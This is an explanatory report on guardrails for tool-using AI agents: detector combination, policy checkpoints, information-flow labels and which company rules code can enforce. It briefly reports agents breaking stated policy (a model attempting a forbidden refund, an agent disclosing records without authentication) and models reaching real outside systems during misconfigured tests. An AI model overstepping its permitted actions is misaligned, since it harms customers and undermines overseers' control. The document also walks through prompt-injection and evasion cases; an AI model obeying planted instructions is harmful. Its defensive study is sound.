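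### Combining several detectors

A rule with a single yes-or-no input, such as the airline's fee flow, can't be more reliable than that input. A rule that combines several inputs can be much more or much less reliable than any one of them. For example, suppose three detectors each catch 80% of harmful messages and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent.

| Block a message if | Harmful messages caught | Harmless messages blocked |
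| --- | --- | --- |
| One particular detector flags it | 80% | 5% |
| Any of the three flags it | 99.2% | 14.3% |
| At least two flag it | 89.6% | 0.7% |
| All three flag it | 51.2% | 0.01% |

The majority rule makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single detector. But if the detectors always made the same mistakes, every row would show 80% and 5%.

A rule that blocks a message when any detector fires gets worse as detectors are added. Suppose a guardrail looks for 100 different concepts and each detector wrongly fires on 2% of harmless messages. If the errors are independent, the rule will block 87% of harmless messages. Requiring at least five detectors to fire reduces this to about 5%, but lets through harmful messages that involve only a few of the concepts.

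A rule cannot recover information that the detectors missed. If a forbidden message and a permitted one produce the same scores, any deterministic rule that uses only those scores must treat them alike.

*R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) uses logical rules to combine detectors. Each detector estimates the probability that a message belongs to one category, such as self-harm, and another estimate gives the probability that the message is unsafe overall. The rules connect these categories, for example that instructions for self-harm count as self-harm and that self-harm is unsafe. Each rule has a weight, so a combination of labels that breaks a rule becomes less likely but not impossible.

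A possible world $\mu$ assigns 0 or 1 to every label. If $p_i$ is the detector's probability for label $i$, and rule $R_j$ has weight $w_j$, the world receives the score

$$F(\mu) = \prod_i \bigl(p_i\mu_i + (1-p_i)(1-\mu_i)\bigr)\; \exp\Bigl(\sum_j w_j\,\mathbb{1}[\mu \text{ satisfies } R_j]\Bigr)$$

The probability that the message is unsafe is the total score of all worlds where it is unsafe, divided by the total score of all worlds.

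Suppose the detectors give self-harm a probability of 0.8 and unsafe a probability of 0.4, and the only rule, which has weight 2, is that self-harm implies unsafe. Satisfying the rule multiplies a world's score by $e^2$, or about 7.39.

| Self-harm | Unsafe | Probability from the detectors | Satisfies the rule | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | Yes | 0.89 |
| No | Yes | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | Yes | 0.59 |
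| Yes | No | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | No | 0.48 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | Yes | 2.36 |

The two unsafe worlds have a combined score of 2.95 out of 4.32, so the probability that the message is unsafe rises from 0.40 to 0.68. With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail now blocks a message it would otherwise have let through. But if the self-harm detector wrongly gives the message 0.1 instead of 0.8, the same calculation yields only 0.42 and the message passes.

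The number of possible worlds doubles with every label, so 20 categories and the overall verdict produce about two million. Kang and Li therefore group related categories and work through the groups one after another. Four groups of five categories need only 256 worlds in total. In their tests, this took 6% as long and gave nearly the same results.

Kang and Li compared their logic with a simple rule that takes the highest score from the same detectors. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every unsafe message scores higher than every safe one. Averaged over six test sets, the logic scored 0.869 and the simple rule 0.816. On one set, which they wrote themselves to include misleading wording, adding detectors made the simple rule worse than Llama Guard alone (0.653 against 0.737). The logic scored 0.758 on the same set.

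Logic caught 98.7% of harmful prompts that attackers had altered to avoid detection, while the simple rule caught 74.7%. The test included no harmless prompts, so it doesn't show how many of those the guardrail would block at the same threshold.

Kang and Li's rules were open to inspection, and adding a category meant adding a detector and editing the rules. But someone has to write the rules and keep them consistent, and a logical link between two categories helps only if at least one detector responds to the message.

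Anthropic's results support the point about independent errors. On attempts to evade the guard, scores from its probe and its separate classifier agreed less closely than scores from two separate classifiers. Pairing the probe with the classifier also worked best. Cunningham and colleagues chose the mixing weights on the test data, which favours combinations somewhat, but equal weights did almost as well.

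### How guards perform in other people's tests

Most of these figures come from the people who built the guard. Tests by others tend to show worse results, although many of the testers are promoting a competing guard. Kang and Li, for example, ran three established detectors with a threshold of 0.5 on a set of harmful prompts, and then on versions altered to avoid detection.

| Detector | Original prompts caught | Altered prompts caught, average |
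| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard | 82.4% | 61.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 64.5% | 44.2% |
| ToxicChat-T5 | 54.1% | 40.5% |

These results are from 2024, and vendors have released newer guards since. A lower threshold would also have caught more, but with more false alarms. Still, even with the original, undisguised prompts, the best of the three detectors missed more than one in six.

A guard's verdict can also change when nobody is trying to deceive it. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that some verdicts changed in systems that retrieve documents and add them to the model's input. More extensive reasoning by GPT-oss-120B, a large open model, reduced these changes by only about 0.5% for checks on prompts and 1.5% for checks on answers, and the paper describes the extra computation as impractical for a live guardrail.

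The airline's assistant retrieves booking records and fare conditions in almost every conversation, so error rates measured on short, isolated messages may not apply to it. The airline should test a guard on complete conversations, including the retrieved documents.

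## How can rules limit what an agent does?

A tool call has a fixed form, so ordinary code placed between the agent and its tools can check the call's arguments against the airline's records before the function runs, without a judge model.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose customer 88 has logged in and owns tickets 417 and 482. The airline lets only the owner cancel a ticket, and only before the first flight. It also wants the customer to confirm any cancellation that costs more than €200. When the model writes a call to `cancel_ticket`, the checkpoint goes through six steps:

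1. Parse the call into a function name and arguments, and reject it if this fails.
2. Validate the arguments. The ticket number must be a whole number, and the call may contain no other fields.
3. Look up the facts that the rules need. The customer number comes from the login, while the owner, flight status and cost come from the booking database.
4. Evaluate the rules on those facts.
5. Allow the call, deny it, or hold it and ask the customer.
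6. Send the model the result or the reason for the refusal.

| Ticket in the call | Owner | Any part flown? | Cost | Decision | Message to the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 417 | 88 | No | €60 | Allow | Ticket 417 cancelled |
| 482 | 88 | No | €340 | Ask | Waiting for the customer to confirm |
| 530 | 91 | No | €60 | Deny | No such ticket on this account |

Giving the reason for blocking a call helps the model correct its next one, but it can also reveal information. An impostor who reads "Ticket 530 belongs to someone else" would learn that the ticket exists.

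When several rules apply to one call, the checkpoint needs a way to settle conflicts. *Agentao* (2026) presents software that runs agents and applies prohibitions first. It denies calls that are never safe, then any call that changes data while the agent is in read-only mode, then calls that match a deny rule. It consults the host application's rules only after these checks. The software can also hide tools from the model, but it still checks each call because a hidden tool is not necessarily forbidden.

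### Preconditions

A precondition is a fact that must hold when the call runs, such as that the customer owns the ticket. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. A shop refunds purchases only to the original payment method or an existing gift card, but a simulated customer who paid by credit card insists on a refund to PayPal and threatens to complain.

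Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the policy in its system prompt and still attempted the PayPal refund. Agent-C, a system by Kamath and colleagues, compared the payment method in the call with the one recorded for the order and blocked the refund. The agent then passed the case to a human.

A checkpoint enforces the rule that the programmer wrote, which may differ from the one the shop intended. The code for this refund rule accepts the original payment method or any payment identifier that contains the text "gift_card". It doesn't check that the card exists or belongs to the customer, so the money could go to someone else's card unless the refund function checks this itself.

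### Order rules

Some rules, such as "use no other tool until the customer has authenticated", depend on what happened earlier. A two-state automaton can enforce this rule.

| Current state | `authenticate_user` succeeds | `authenticate_user` fails | Any other call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not authenticated | Move to "authenticated" | Stay | Deny |
| Authenticated | Stay | Move to "not authenticated" | Apply the remaining rules |

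If the agent requests a booking before logging in, the checkpoint denies the call. It also denies a booking request after a failed login, because only a successful login leads to the "authenticated" state. The automaton can enforce this rule because every violation happens at a particular call, which the checkpoint can refuse before it runs.

Two states record that someone has authenticated, but not who, so a customer could log in and then ask for a stranger's booking. Agent-C therefore combines the ordering rule with preconditions. Before the agent may look up an order, it must have found the customer by email, and the order must exist and belong to that customer. In one test that used the judge model DynaGuard instead, the agent looked up an order and disclosed its details without authenticating the customer.

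Agent-C keeps a record of every call, its result and the relevant data. It translates the rules into logical formulas and gives them to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. It does this while the model is still writing a call. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C goes back to an earlier token and makes the forbidden choice less likely. With commercial models, which don't reveal all token probabilities, it has the model write the whole call again. It stops trying after a set number of attempts.

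Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on retail and airline tasks:

| Model | Followed the rules, alone | With Agent-C | Completed the task within the rules, alone | With Agent-C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

Agent-C should score 100% by design, since it blocks every call that breaks its rules. The gains in completed tasks are harder to interpret because a task counted only if the agent also followed the policy. An agent could therefore score higher by breaking fewer rules, without finishing more tasks.

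### Confirmation by the user

The ownership check still passes if the model picks the wrong ticket but the customer owns it, so the airline may want the customer to confirm the cancellation. If the model asks the question and interprets the answer, it may describe one ticket and cancel another, or treat "yes, but keep the Friday flight" as consent to cancel everything.

With fixed confirmation, the application instead of the model writes the question, using the call's arguments and the booking record, for example "Cancel ticket 482, Rome to Oslo, 14 May, for €340?" The customer presses a button, and the answer goes to the checkpoint without passing through the model. The consent covers only that call, so if the model changes the ticket number, the customer has to confirm again.

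*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a system called SUDP that ties consent to a standard description of the operation. A separate program holds the passwords and carries out only the operation that the user approved. The paper also points out that an approval can become invalid while the action is still waiting in a queue. If the cost of cancelling ticket 482 rises to €500 during the wait, the airline should ask again.

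*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for rules of this kind. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In one example, a user tells a banking agent to send $100 to Bob. The trigger is a transfer, the check asks whether the recipient is outside the family, and the response is to ask the user. This catches a payment to a colleague who is also called Bob. Other responses stop the agent, run a prepared action, or have the model reconsider. If the model reconsiders, the outcome again depends on a learned model.

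Wang and colleagues first tested AgentSpec on an agent that writes and runs Python code. They gave it 750 risky instructions, and it tried to run code in 422 cases. The rules flagged 333 of these (79%). Most of the unflagged cases belonged to two categories of programming error, but on inspection the agent's code didn't contain those errors. Excluding these two categories, the rules flagged 91%, which fits the paper's claim of more than 90%.

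The researchers also acted as the user who reviews each flagged program. They judged 58 of the 333 to be harmless and let them run, so about one interruption in six was unnecessary.

In a test with household robots, the rules reduced the share of dangerous tasks completed to zero in all ten categories. One rule let the robots pour water only onto listed objects, such as houseplants, which protected a laptop. The share of safe tasks completed also fell, from 58.6% to 54.3%.

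Wang and colleagues wrote these rules by hand from the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks, so the results are weak evidence of how well the rules would work against dangers that nobody described in advance. Rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote from a sample of the cases caught 87% of the risky code. For self-driving cars, o1's rules prevented a traffic violation in five of eight scenarios, while the handwritten rules did so in all eight.

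### Untrusted documents

Suppose a passenger asks the assistant to summarise a letter from a hotel and email the summary to a friend. The letter contains a hidden instruction to send the passenger's bookings to another address. This is an indirect prompt injection, an instruction planted in material the model reads while doing something else.

Here the passenger gives a new address in the conversation, so the checkpoint must distinguish an address that came from the passenger from one that came from the letter. A precondition on the recipient would be enough if the assistant wrote only to customers' registered addresses. Information-flow control tracks where data came from by attaching labels to it and carrying them along as the agent uses the data. Hong and colleagues found that few of the rules they studied needed information-flow control.

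Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system from Microsoft with two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from both is untrusted. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If Anna, Ben and Clara may read one document, and Ben, Clara and David may read another, only Ben and Clara may read a text based on both:

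$$R(xy) = R(x) \cap R(y)$$

The checkpoint can then enforce two rules:

- The agent may take a consequential action only on the basis of trusted data.
- The agent may send data only to people who are all on its list of readers.

A language model complicates this because nobody can reliably tell which part of its input led to a given word. FIDES must therefore treat everything the model writes after reading the letter as untrusted, including the friend's address that the passenger typed. The first rule would then block the email even if the letter were harmless.

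FIDES avoids this by keeping the letter away from the model that plans the task:

1. The planning model calls a tool to read the letter. The software stores the text under the name `letter_1` with the label "untrusted", and the planning model sees only the name.
2. A second model, which has no tools, summarises `letter_1`. The software stores the result as `summary_1`, also untrusted.
3. The planning model calls `send_email` with the address from the passenger's request and `summary_1` as the text.
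4. The checkpoint requires a trusted recipient but accepts untrusted text. It inserts the summary and sends the email.

The hidden line can still spoil the summary, for example by making the second model return an empty one. But it can't change the recipient, because the planning model never receives that line.

Simon Willison proposed this division of labour in 2023 as the "Dual LLM" pattern. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) lists CaMeL as an implementation of it. CaMeL separates control flow (which tools run and in what order) from data flow (the values that pass between them). According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), CaMeL also restricts how outside data can influence the agent's behaviour. In the hotel example, the plan to read, summarise and send comes from the passenger's request, and the letter can affect only the content of the summary.

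Some tasks need a plan that depends on the document. If the passenger says "cancel my ticket if the hotel is full", the planning model needs information from the letter. FIDES can use constrained decoding to limit the second model's answer to yes or no. The answer is still untrusted, but a single bit is too small to contain a planted instruction, so a policy can accept the answer where it would reject free text.

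Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted attacks. The last column gives the plain average of the four settings.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent, label checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES, no label checks | 21 | 61% |
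| FIDES, label checks | 0 | 50% |

Label checks stopped all the attacks on both agents, and they caused FIDES to fail fewer tasks than the other agent. FIDES still completed far fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. Some of these failures are intended, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is what an attacker would want it to do. Others occurred because the model often confused the names of stored texts. A stronger model made fewer of these mistakes, and FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with o1, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

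The zeros depend partly on how the researchers set up the test. They marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels matched the attacks exactly. An airline would have to label its data without knowing the attacks in advance. The researchers also excluded attacks that the policy permits, such as some Slack messages, and attacks that only altered a text.

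### Why implicit flows are hard to stop

Labels follow data that an agent copies or summarises, but an action can reveal information without containing any of it. Suppose a rule lets only airline staff read a passenger's medical note. If the note mentions a wheelchair, the assistant sends an outside company a standard message, "Please meet flight 212 at the gate". The message contains nothing from the note, so the rule allows it, but the company can guess what the note says. Researchers call this an implicit flow.

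FIDES guarantees a weaker property called explicit secrecy. Let $g$ be the effect of one particular sequence of tool calls, and let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be two databases that differ only in secret entries. Explicit secrecy requires $g(d_1)$ and $g(d_2)$ to have the same public entries. It does not limit how secret data affects the choice of sequence, and in the wheelchair example that choice reveals the information.

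A stronger property, non-interference, would require the public effects to be the same whatever the secret data contains. Costa and colleagues consider this too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any call with public effects after the agent has read a secret. For example, after opening a medical note, the assistant could not send any outside messages, even about an unrelated booking.

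Untrusted data can influence an agent in the same way. If the agent takes one yes-or-no answer from a letter, the letter's author can choose between two actions. Ten such answers can distinguish 1,024 cases, enough to pick a particular customer from a long list. A policy that accepts yes-or-no answers should therefore limit how many the agent may use.

*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested FIDES on 40 cases in which untrusted data influenced an agent through its decisions. FIDES detected 17, and the paper's own system, NeuroTaint, detected 37. On 140 cases in which the untrusted data had no influence, FIDES raised 94 false alarms and NeuroTaint raised one. But NeuroTaint raised false alarms in all 14 cases made deliberately confusing with several sources or overlapping topics, compared with nine for FIDES. These results come from the makers of a rival system, but the pattern is plausible because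 FIDES labels everything derived from a source, whether or not the source mattered, and doesn't fully track influence through decisions.

Avoiding the problem when designing the agent is often easier. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports guidance from specialists at AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They advise against combining access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with outsiders in one agent. For example, an assistant that reads letters from hotels but can't see other bookings has much less to leak.

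### Rules that change with the task

The airline can write its rules in advance because its assistant does only a few kinds of work. A personal assistant may need to send emails for one task but not for the next. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write a separate policy for each task. The policy lists the permitted tools and arguments, and code then blocks any call that matches no rule.

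In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the instructions in an email from Alice. The policy changes as the agent learns more:

| What the agent has learned | Proposed change | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user's request | Allow a search for Alice's email | Starting policy |
| The email asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack | Also allow reading emails and sending Slack messages | Needs approval |
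| The user's Slack name | Allow Slack messages only to that name | Automatic |
| A planted instruction to forward the inbox | Also allow sending emails | Needs approval |

An SMT solver compares the old and new policies. If the new policy $P'$ allows only calls that the old policy $P$ already allowed, Progent applies it automatically:

$$P' \subseteq P$$

Expanding an agent's permissions requires approval, so an attacker who fools the language model can get it to propose a new permission but not to grant one. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement.

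On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another set of attack tests, the rates were 70.3% without it and 3.9% with it. The code applies each policy exactly, but a language model writes the policies, so an attack can still succeed through a call that the policy allows.

Only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo needed approval, so a person could review them without much work. Progent can also deny or approve all expansions automatically. Automatic denial would stop the agent in the example from completing the user's request, while automatic approval would grant the permission that the planted instruction needs.

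*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent checks only tool calls, so it does not stop an attack on the text of an answer, and most checkpoints of this kind would not either.

### Policy engines in commercial use

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that approving a broad tool before work begins offers weak protection because nobody yet knows which calls the agent will make. A policy engine can instead decide on each call. It receives a request with some facts and returns a decision. Because the engine is a separate program, the airline can change its rules without changing the agent.

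Since March 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) has sold a service that checks agents' tool calls against rules (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Agents send their calls to a gateway, which applies policies written in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed.

A Cedar policy either permits or forbids an action. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains that a call goes through only if at least one permit policy matches it and no forbid policy does. The order of the policies doesn't matter.

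Cedar conditions can combine facts from two sources. In AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a shop gives bulk discounts to platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's status comes from a signed login token, which the model can't change. The quantity comes from the model's tool call, so the policy can limit it but can't check whether it matches what the customer asked for.

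The airline's ownership rule needs a third source of information, because neither the token nor the call normally shows who owns ticket 417. The airline could put each customer's ticket numbers in the token or, more simply, leave the ownership check in `cancel_ticket`. For rules about the order of actions, something else has to record whether the customer has authenticated, because Cedar has no loops and keeps no state between requests.

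These limits allow software to analyse Cedar policies mathematically. For example, AWS's tool finds a rule that can never apply because it requires a customer to be both gold and platinum, and one that always applies because it covers both orders of at least 100 items and orders of fewer than 100. The tool can also compare two versions of a policy. In one example, a programmer adds a condition to an exception for limited-edition products. The tool reports that the new policy allows more than the old one, such as a discount on 73 limited-edition items, even though the change looks stricter.

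AWS also lets administrators describe a rule in English. A language model translates it into Cedar, and the analysis then looks for mistakes. But a logically sound rule can still be wrong. One example in AWS's documentation sets a refund limit of "$500 or less", while the code requires an amount below 500, so a refund of exactly $500 would fail. Comparing two policies would reveal this only if someone had already written the correct one.

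Guidance reported by Help Net Security describes blocking tool calls by default as the most critical pattern for securing agents. It names Cedar and Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine, as ways to do this at scale. AWS specialists helped write the guidance and AWS sells a service based on Cedar, but the advice applies whichever engine a company chooses.

### What the guarantee assumes

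A checkpoint can guarantee that no forbidden call runs, but only if every call passes through it, it has the right facts, it can identify who is making the call, and nobody can tamper with it.

Security engineers call the first condition complete mediation. An agent that can run its own programs or control a web browser may be able to cancel a ticket without calling `cancel_ticket`. AWS's service checks only calls that go through its gateway. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) stresses that a company needs evidence of where all the protected entry points are, so it has to keep an inventory of them and update it whenever the system changes. Zhou and Zhang describe tools that check at a lower level, where different routes to the same action meet. ceLLMate inspects the requests a browser sends, and AgentBound confines the programs that run an agent's tools.

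In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that misconfigured evaluations had let Anthropic's models reach real outside systems. Rules that limit an agent to approved tools can't contain it if a configuration error gives it another way to reach outside systems.

The facts can also change between the check and the action. Suppose the airline limits refunds to €500 per customer per day, and an agent requests two refunds of €300 at once. If the checkpoint evaluates both before recording either, each appears to be within the limit, and the airline pays €600. To prevent this, the database should check the limit and record the refund in one step. Zhou and Zhang note that the guarantee of a system called Bounded Agents similarly depends on deciding on one request at a time. If the connection fails after a refund, the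 agent may also request it again because it doesn't know whether the payment went through.

Identity becomes harder to establish when one agent passes work to another. If the airline's assistant asks a second agent to rebook a passenger, the second agent needs permission to act for that passenger and nobody else. Zhou and Zhang describe signed tokens that let each agent add restrictions but not remove any. However, a language model may set the token's initial scope, and if that scope is too broad, the token will still have a valid signature.

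Finally, the agent must not be able to alter the checkpoint or its rules. AWS recommends running the check outside both the agent and its tools. AgentSpec instead hooks into the software that runs the agent, which is convenient but leaves the check less separate from the agent, especially if the agent can execute code. Keeping passwords from the agent adds further protection. If only the checkpoint can log in to the booking database, an agent that reaches the database by another route still can't cancel a ticket.

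## How many of the rules that organisations want can be enforced by code?

A checkpoint can enforce a rule only if a programmer can write the rule as code. Hong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University estimated how often this is possible, using the policies in benchmarks (published sets of test tasks) as a stand-in for the policies of real companies.

### Rules that nobody has stated

They found 80 benchmarks, from January 2022 to March 2026, that test the safety or security of agents with tools. They called a requirement verifiable if it is clear enough for someone to check the agent's actions against it.

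| Policy given to the agent | General-purpose agents | Agents for one domain | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 38 | 11 | 49 |
| Vague goals only | 14 | 5 | 19 |
| Verifiable rules | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Verifiable rules for single tasks | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Unclear | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The first two rows add up to 68 benchmarks (85%) with no verifiable requirement. One vague goal requires the agent to refuse anything "unsafe" but doesn't define the word. AgentHarm expects an agent to refuse to forge a passport but never instructs it to put safety ahead of the user's request.

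Benchmark designers disagree about what common sense requires, so it can't substitute for missing rules. To pass MobileSafetyBench, an agent must always ask permission before it shares private information, while in MPCI the right answer depends on the social context. One task in CRMArena-Pro, a set of sales tasks, requires the agent to refuse to judge whether a sales lead is qualified, while another requires it to answer an almost identical question, so no single rule would satisfy both.

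Each of the five benchmarks with general verifiable rules covers agents for a single domain. An airline can write rules for each of its assistant's few tools, but writing rules to constrain an agent that can browse the web and run programs is much harder.

The 85% figure applies to how researchers write tests, and companies may do better or worse. An airline, for example, already has its fare conditions and refund policy in writing, although these may also contain words such as "reasonable".

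### Three policies, rule by rule

Hong and colleagues then examined three policies in detail. Two came from the benchmarks τ²-Bench (customer service) and CAR-bench (an in-car voice assistant). The third benchmark, MedAgentBench, tests a medical records assistant and had no safety policy, so the researchers had GPT-5.2 write 50 rules. They added 38 more from an automated hazard analysis, which lists ways a system could cause harm and derives rules to prevent that harm.

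Researchers reduced the 120 sentences of the τ²-Bench policy to 51 requirements by setting aside statements that no check on the agent could enforce, such as background facts about what a customer's profile contains. They then judged whether any of six kinds of symbolic check could enforce each requirement.

| Policy | Requirements | Enforceable by code | Share of enforceable rules that need only a check on the tool call |
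| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| τ²-Bench | 51 | 42 (82%) | 81% |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 17 (94%) | 65% |
| MedAgentBench | 57 | 34 (60%) | 47% |
| All three | 126 | 93 (74%) | |

Simple checks are enough for 95% of the enforceable rules. They cover a call's arguments, schemas, user confirmation and fixed reply texts. Only five rules, all for MedAgentBench, need code that tracks the order of actions or the flow of information.

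The 74% depends heavily on the choice of policies. Without the policy that a model wrote, the share would be 59 of 69, or 86%. Hong and colleagues call their estimate a conservative lower bound because other kinds of check might cover more rules. But they wrote no code for ten of the medical rules they counted as enforceable, because these require expert knowledge, such as the right dosage units for each medicine.

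### What happened when the checks ran

Hong and colleagues next ran agents on all three benchmarks with and without guardrails. The full policy was in the system prompt every time, and another language model played the user. For the medical tasks, they tried two unguarded versions of the agent, one with two general tools for sending web requests and the other with eight tools for specific jobs, such as looking up a patient.

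The researchers counted violations without guardrails by running the same checks but only recording what they would have blocked. When a check needed an argument that the original tool lacked, such as the customer's number, the researchers paused the run, went back one step and asked the model to repeat the call with that argument. They then resumed the original run.

| Tasks | Model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, no guardrails | Tasks completed, no guardrails | Tasks completed, guardrails | p-value |
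| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline (50) | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% | 0.18 |
| Airline (50) | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% | 1.00 |
| Car (100) | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% | below 0.01 |
| Medical (300), eight tools | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% | below 0.01 |
| Medical (300), two tools | GPT-5 | 39% | 64% | 67% | 0.27 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference in completed tasks at least as large as the one observed if guardrails had no effect. The gains were significant for the car tasks and for the medical tasks with eight tools. GPT-4o's gain on the airline tasks was six tasks out of 50 and could easily be due to chance. The results are better evidence that guardrails did not greatly reduce task success than that they improved it.

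In another 50 medical tasks, the simulated user tried to manipulate GPT-5 into breaking a rule. GPT-5 broke the rule in 62% of runs with eight tools and 78% of runs with two.

With guardrails, there were no violations in any test, but as with Agent-C, this follows from the design. For the medical tasks, this result covers only the 23 rules that the researchers had coded. The violation rates without guardrails may be somewhat too high, because a run also counted as a violation if the model couldn't supply the extra argument.

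Models newer than these two may break fewer rules, but *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, October 2026) still reported that putting a policy in an agent's prompt does not reliably prevent violations.

Another test suggests that the way guardrails refuse a call affects how many tasks agents complete. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested five small and medium-sized Qwen models on retail, airline and telecom tasks from τ²-Bench. The models completed 72.7% of tasks without guardrails. This fell significantly, to 68.9%, when a blocked agent was told only that its call had not run (p = 0.007). When the agent was also given the broken rule and a hint, the rate was 70.9%, not significantly different from the rate without guardrails (p = 0.21).

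The rules must also allow the actions that the work requires. On DTap, a second benchmark, Sankar and colleagues let agents read data but not change it. Success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, although it stayed the same in telecom, where few tasks required changes.

They also found far fewer violations than Hong and colleagues did. Of 1,390 unguarded τ²-Bench runs, at least 28 (2%) contained a forbidden call that ran and changed data. Hong and colleagues counted any call that their guardrails would have rejected, including calls with no lasting effect, and tested other models on different tasks. Readers therefore need to know what a study counts as a violation to interpret its violation rate.

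### Four kinds of rule that resist

The 33 requirements that code probably can't enforce fall into four main groups.

Some rules concern tone, such as a rule that a medical assistant must stay neutral. Others forbid unsupported statements, like the airline's rule about facts. Whether a response breaks either kind of rule depends on the meaning or style of free text.

A third group of rules sets the steps a conversation must follow. The τ²-Bench policy requires the agent to ask for the customer's details before the details of the trip. Code can easily control the order of tool calls, but the agent breaks this rule by asking about the trip too early, before it has called any tool.

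Rules in the last group look precise but require common sense to apply. One example forbids the assistant from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. It is unclear whether a customer who writes "What are you going to do about this?" has asked for compensation.

Developers can sometimes replace such a rule with one that code can enforce. For the booking procedure, Hong and colleagues suggest using separate agents, so that the one that asks about the trip starts only after another has collected the customer's details. The new rule is stricter than the original and requires redesigning the system. It can also annoy customers, because someone who begins with "I need to be in Oslo on Friday" may have to repeat it later.

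For compensation, they suggest blocking the payment function until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". They call this rule weaker but more precise, but it is stricter than the original rule in one way and looser in another. A customer who writes "I want my money back for the hotel" would get nothing, although the original rule allows the payment. If the assistant wrote "Type 'compensation' and I'll send you €100", the payment would go through once the customer did so, although this is the unprompted offer that the airline wanted to prevent.

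If no replacement is acceptable, the company still has to rely on fixed replies, a judge model or a person, or accept the remaining risk.

### When people translate the policy

Code may differ from the rule a company intended, as the shop's refund rule in the Agent-C test showed. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) excludes such errors from the guarantee for its system, FORGE.

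Sankar and colleagues wrote their rules in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They proved that their software applies the rules exactly as written, but the proofs can't show whether a rule matches the original policy. A model drafted the 45 rules and the researchers corrected them by hand. Two of the finished rules are stricter than the benchmark's policy, and these two alone stopped 164 calls.

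Even carefully written rules can have gaps. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used handwritten reference rules for τ²-Bench to measure how often agents broke the policy. The researchers then had a second model review 160 calls and checked the disagreements against the records. They found that the retail rules missed two forbidden actions: refunding to a card that was neither the original one nor a gift card, and exchanging an item for itself. After they added both, the violation rate they measured for their own retail guardrail rose from 3.3% to 6.9%.

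In the same review, it was unclear what counted as "confirmation". If an assistant announces three changes and the customer says "yes", that could cover all three or only the first. Yu and colleagues found that 66.3% of the unguarded agent's calls that changed airline data broke a rule if each change required a separate "yes", compared with 36.8% if one "yes" covered everything announced. A programmer coding this rule must choose one reading, and only the airline knows which it wants.

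People can disagree about what kind of rule a sentence contains. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) cites a test in which two people sorted policy sentences into types, such as permissions and prohibitions. Their agreement was 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

### When a model translates the policy

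Habib and colleagues had a language model translate 714 sentences from four public datasets into access rules. The model filled in a fixed form for each sentence, and ordinary code turned the forms into a policy. The researchers then compared the results from this system and others with the source sentences, without knowing which system had produced each result. Their system was right for 95.7% of the sentences.

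Although this error rate is low for one sentence, a policy of 50 sentences would be entirely correct only about 11% of the time if errors were independent.

Results for complete policies vary widely. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) compared policies in the Cedar language with reference versions for 200 cases. Policies that a model wrote directly were equivalent to the reference in 66.0% of cases. An earlier study cited in the paper reported 45.8% for models that did not reason in writing first and 93.7% for models that did.

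In *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026), generated policies allowed 82.2% of the test requests they should have allowed and denied 98.9% of those they should have denied. The policies deny anything they don't mention, so even an empty policy would score 100% on the second measure. The paper attributes the failures to allow requests mainly to the tests, which were also generated automatically.

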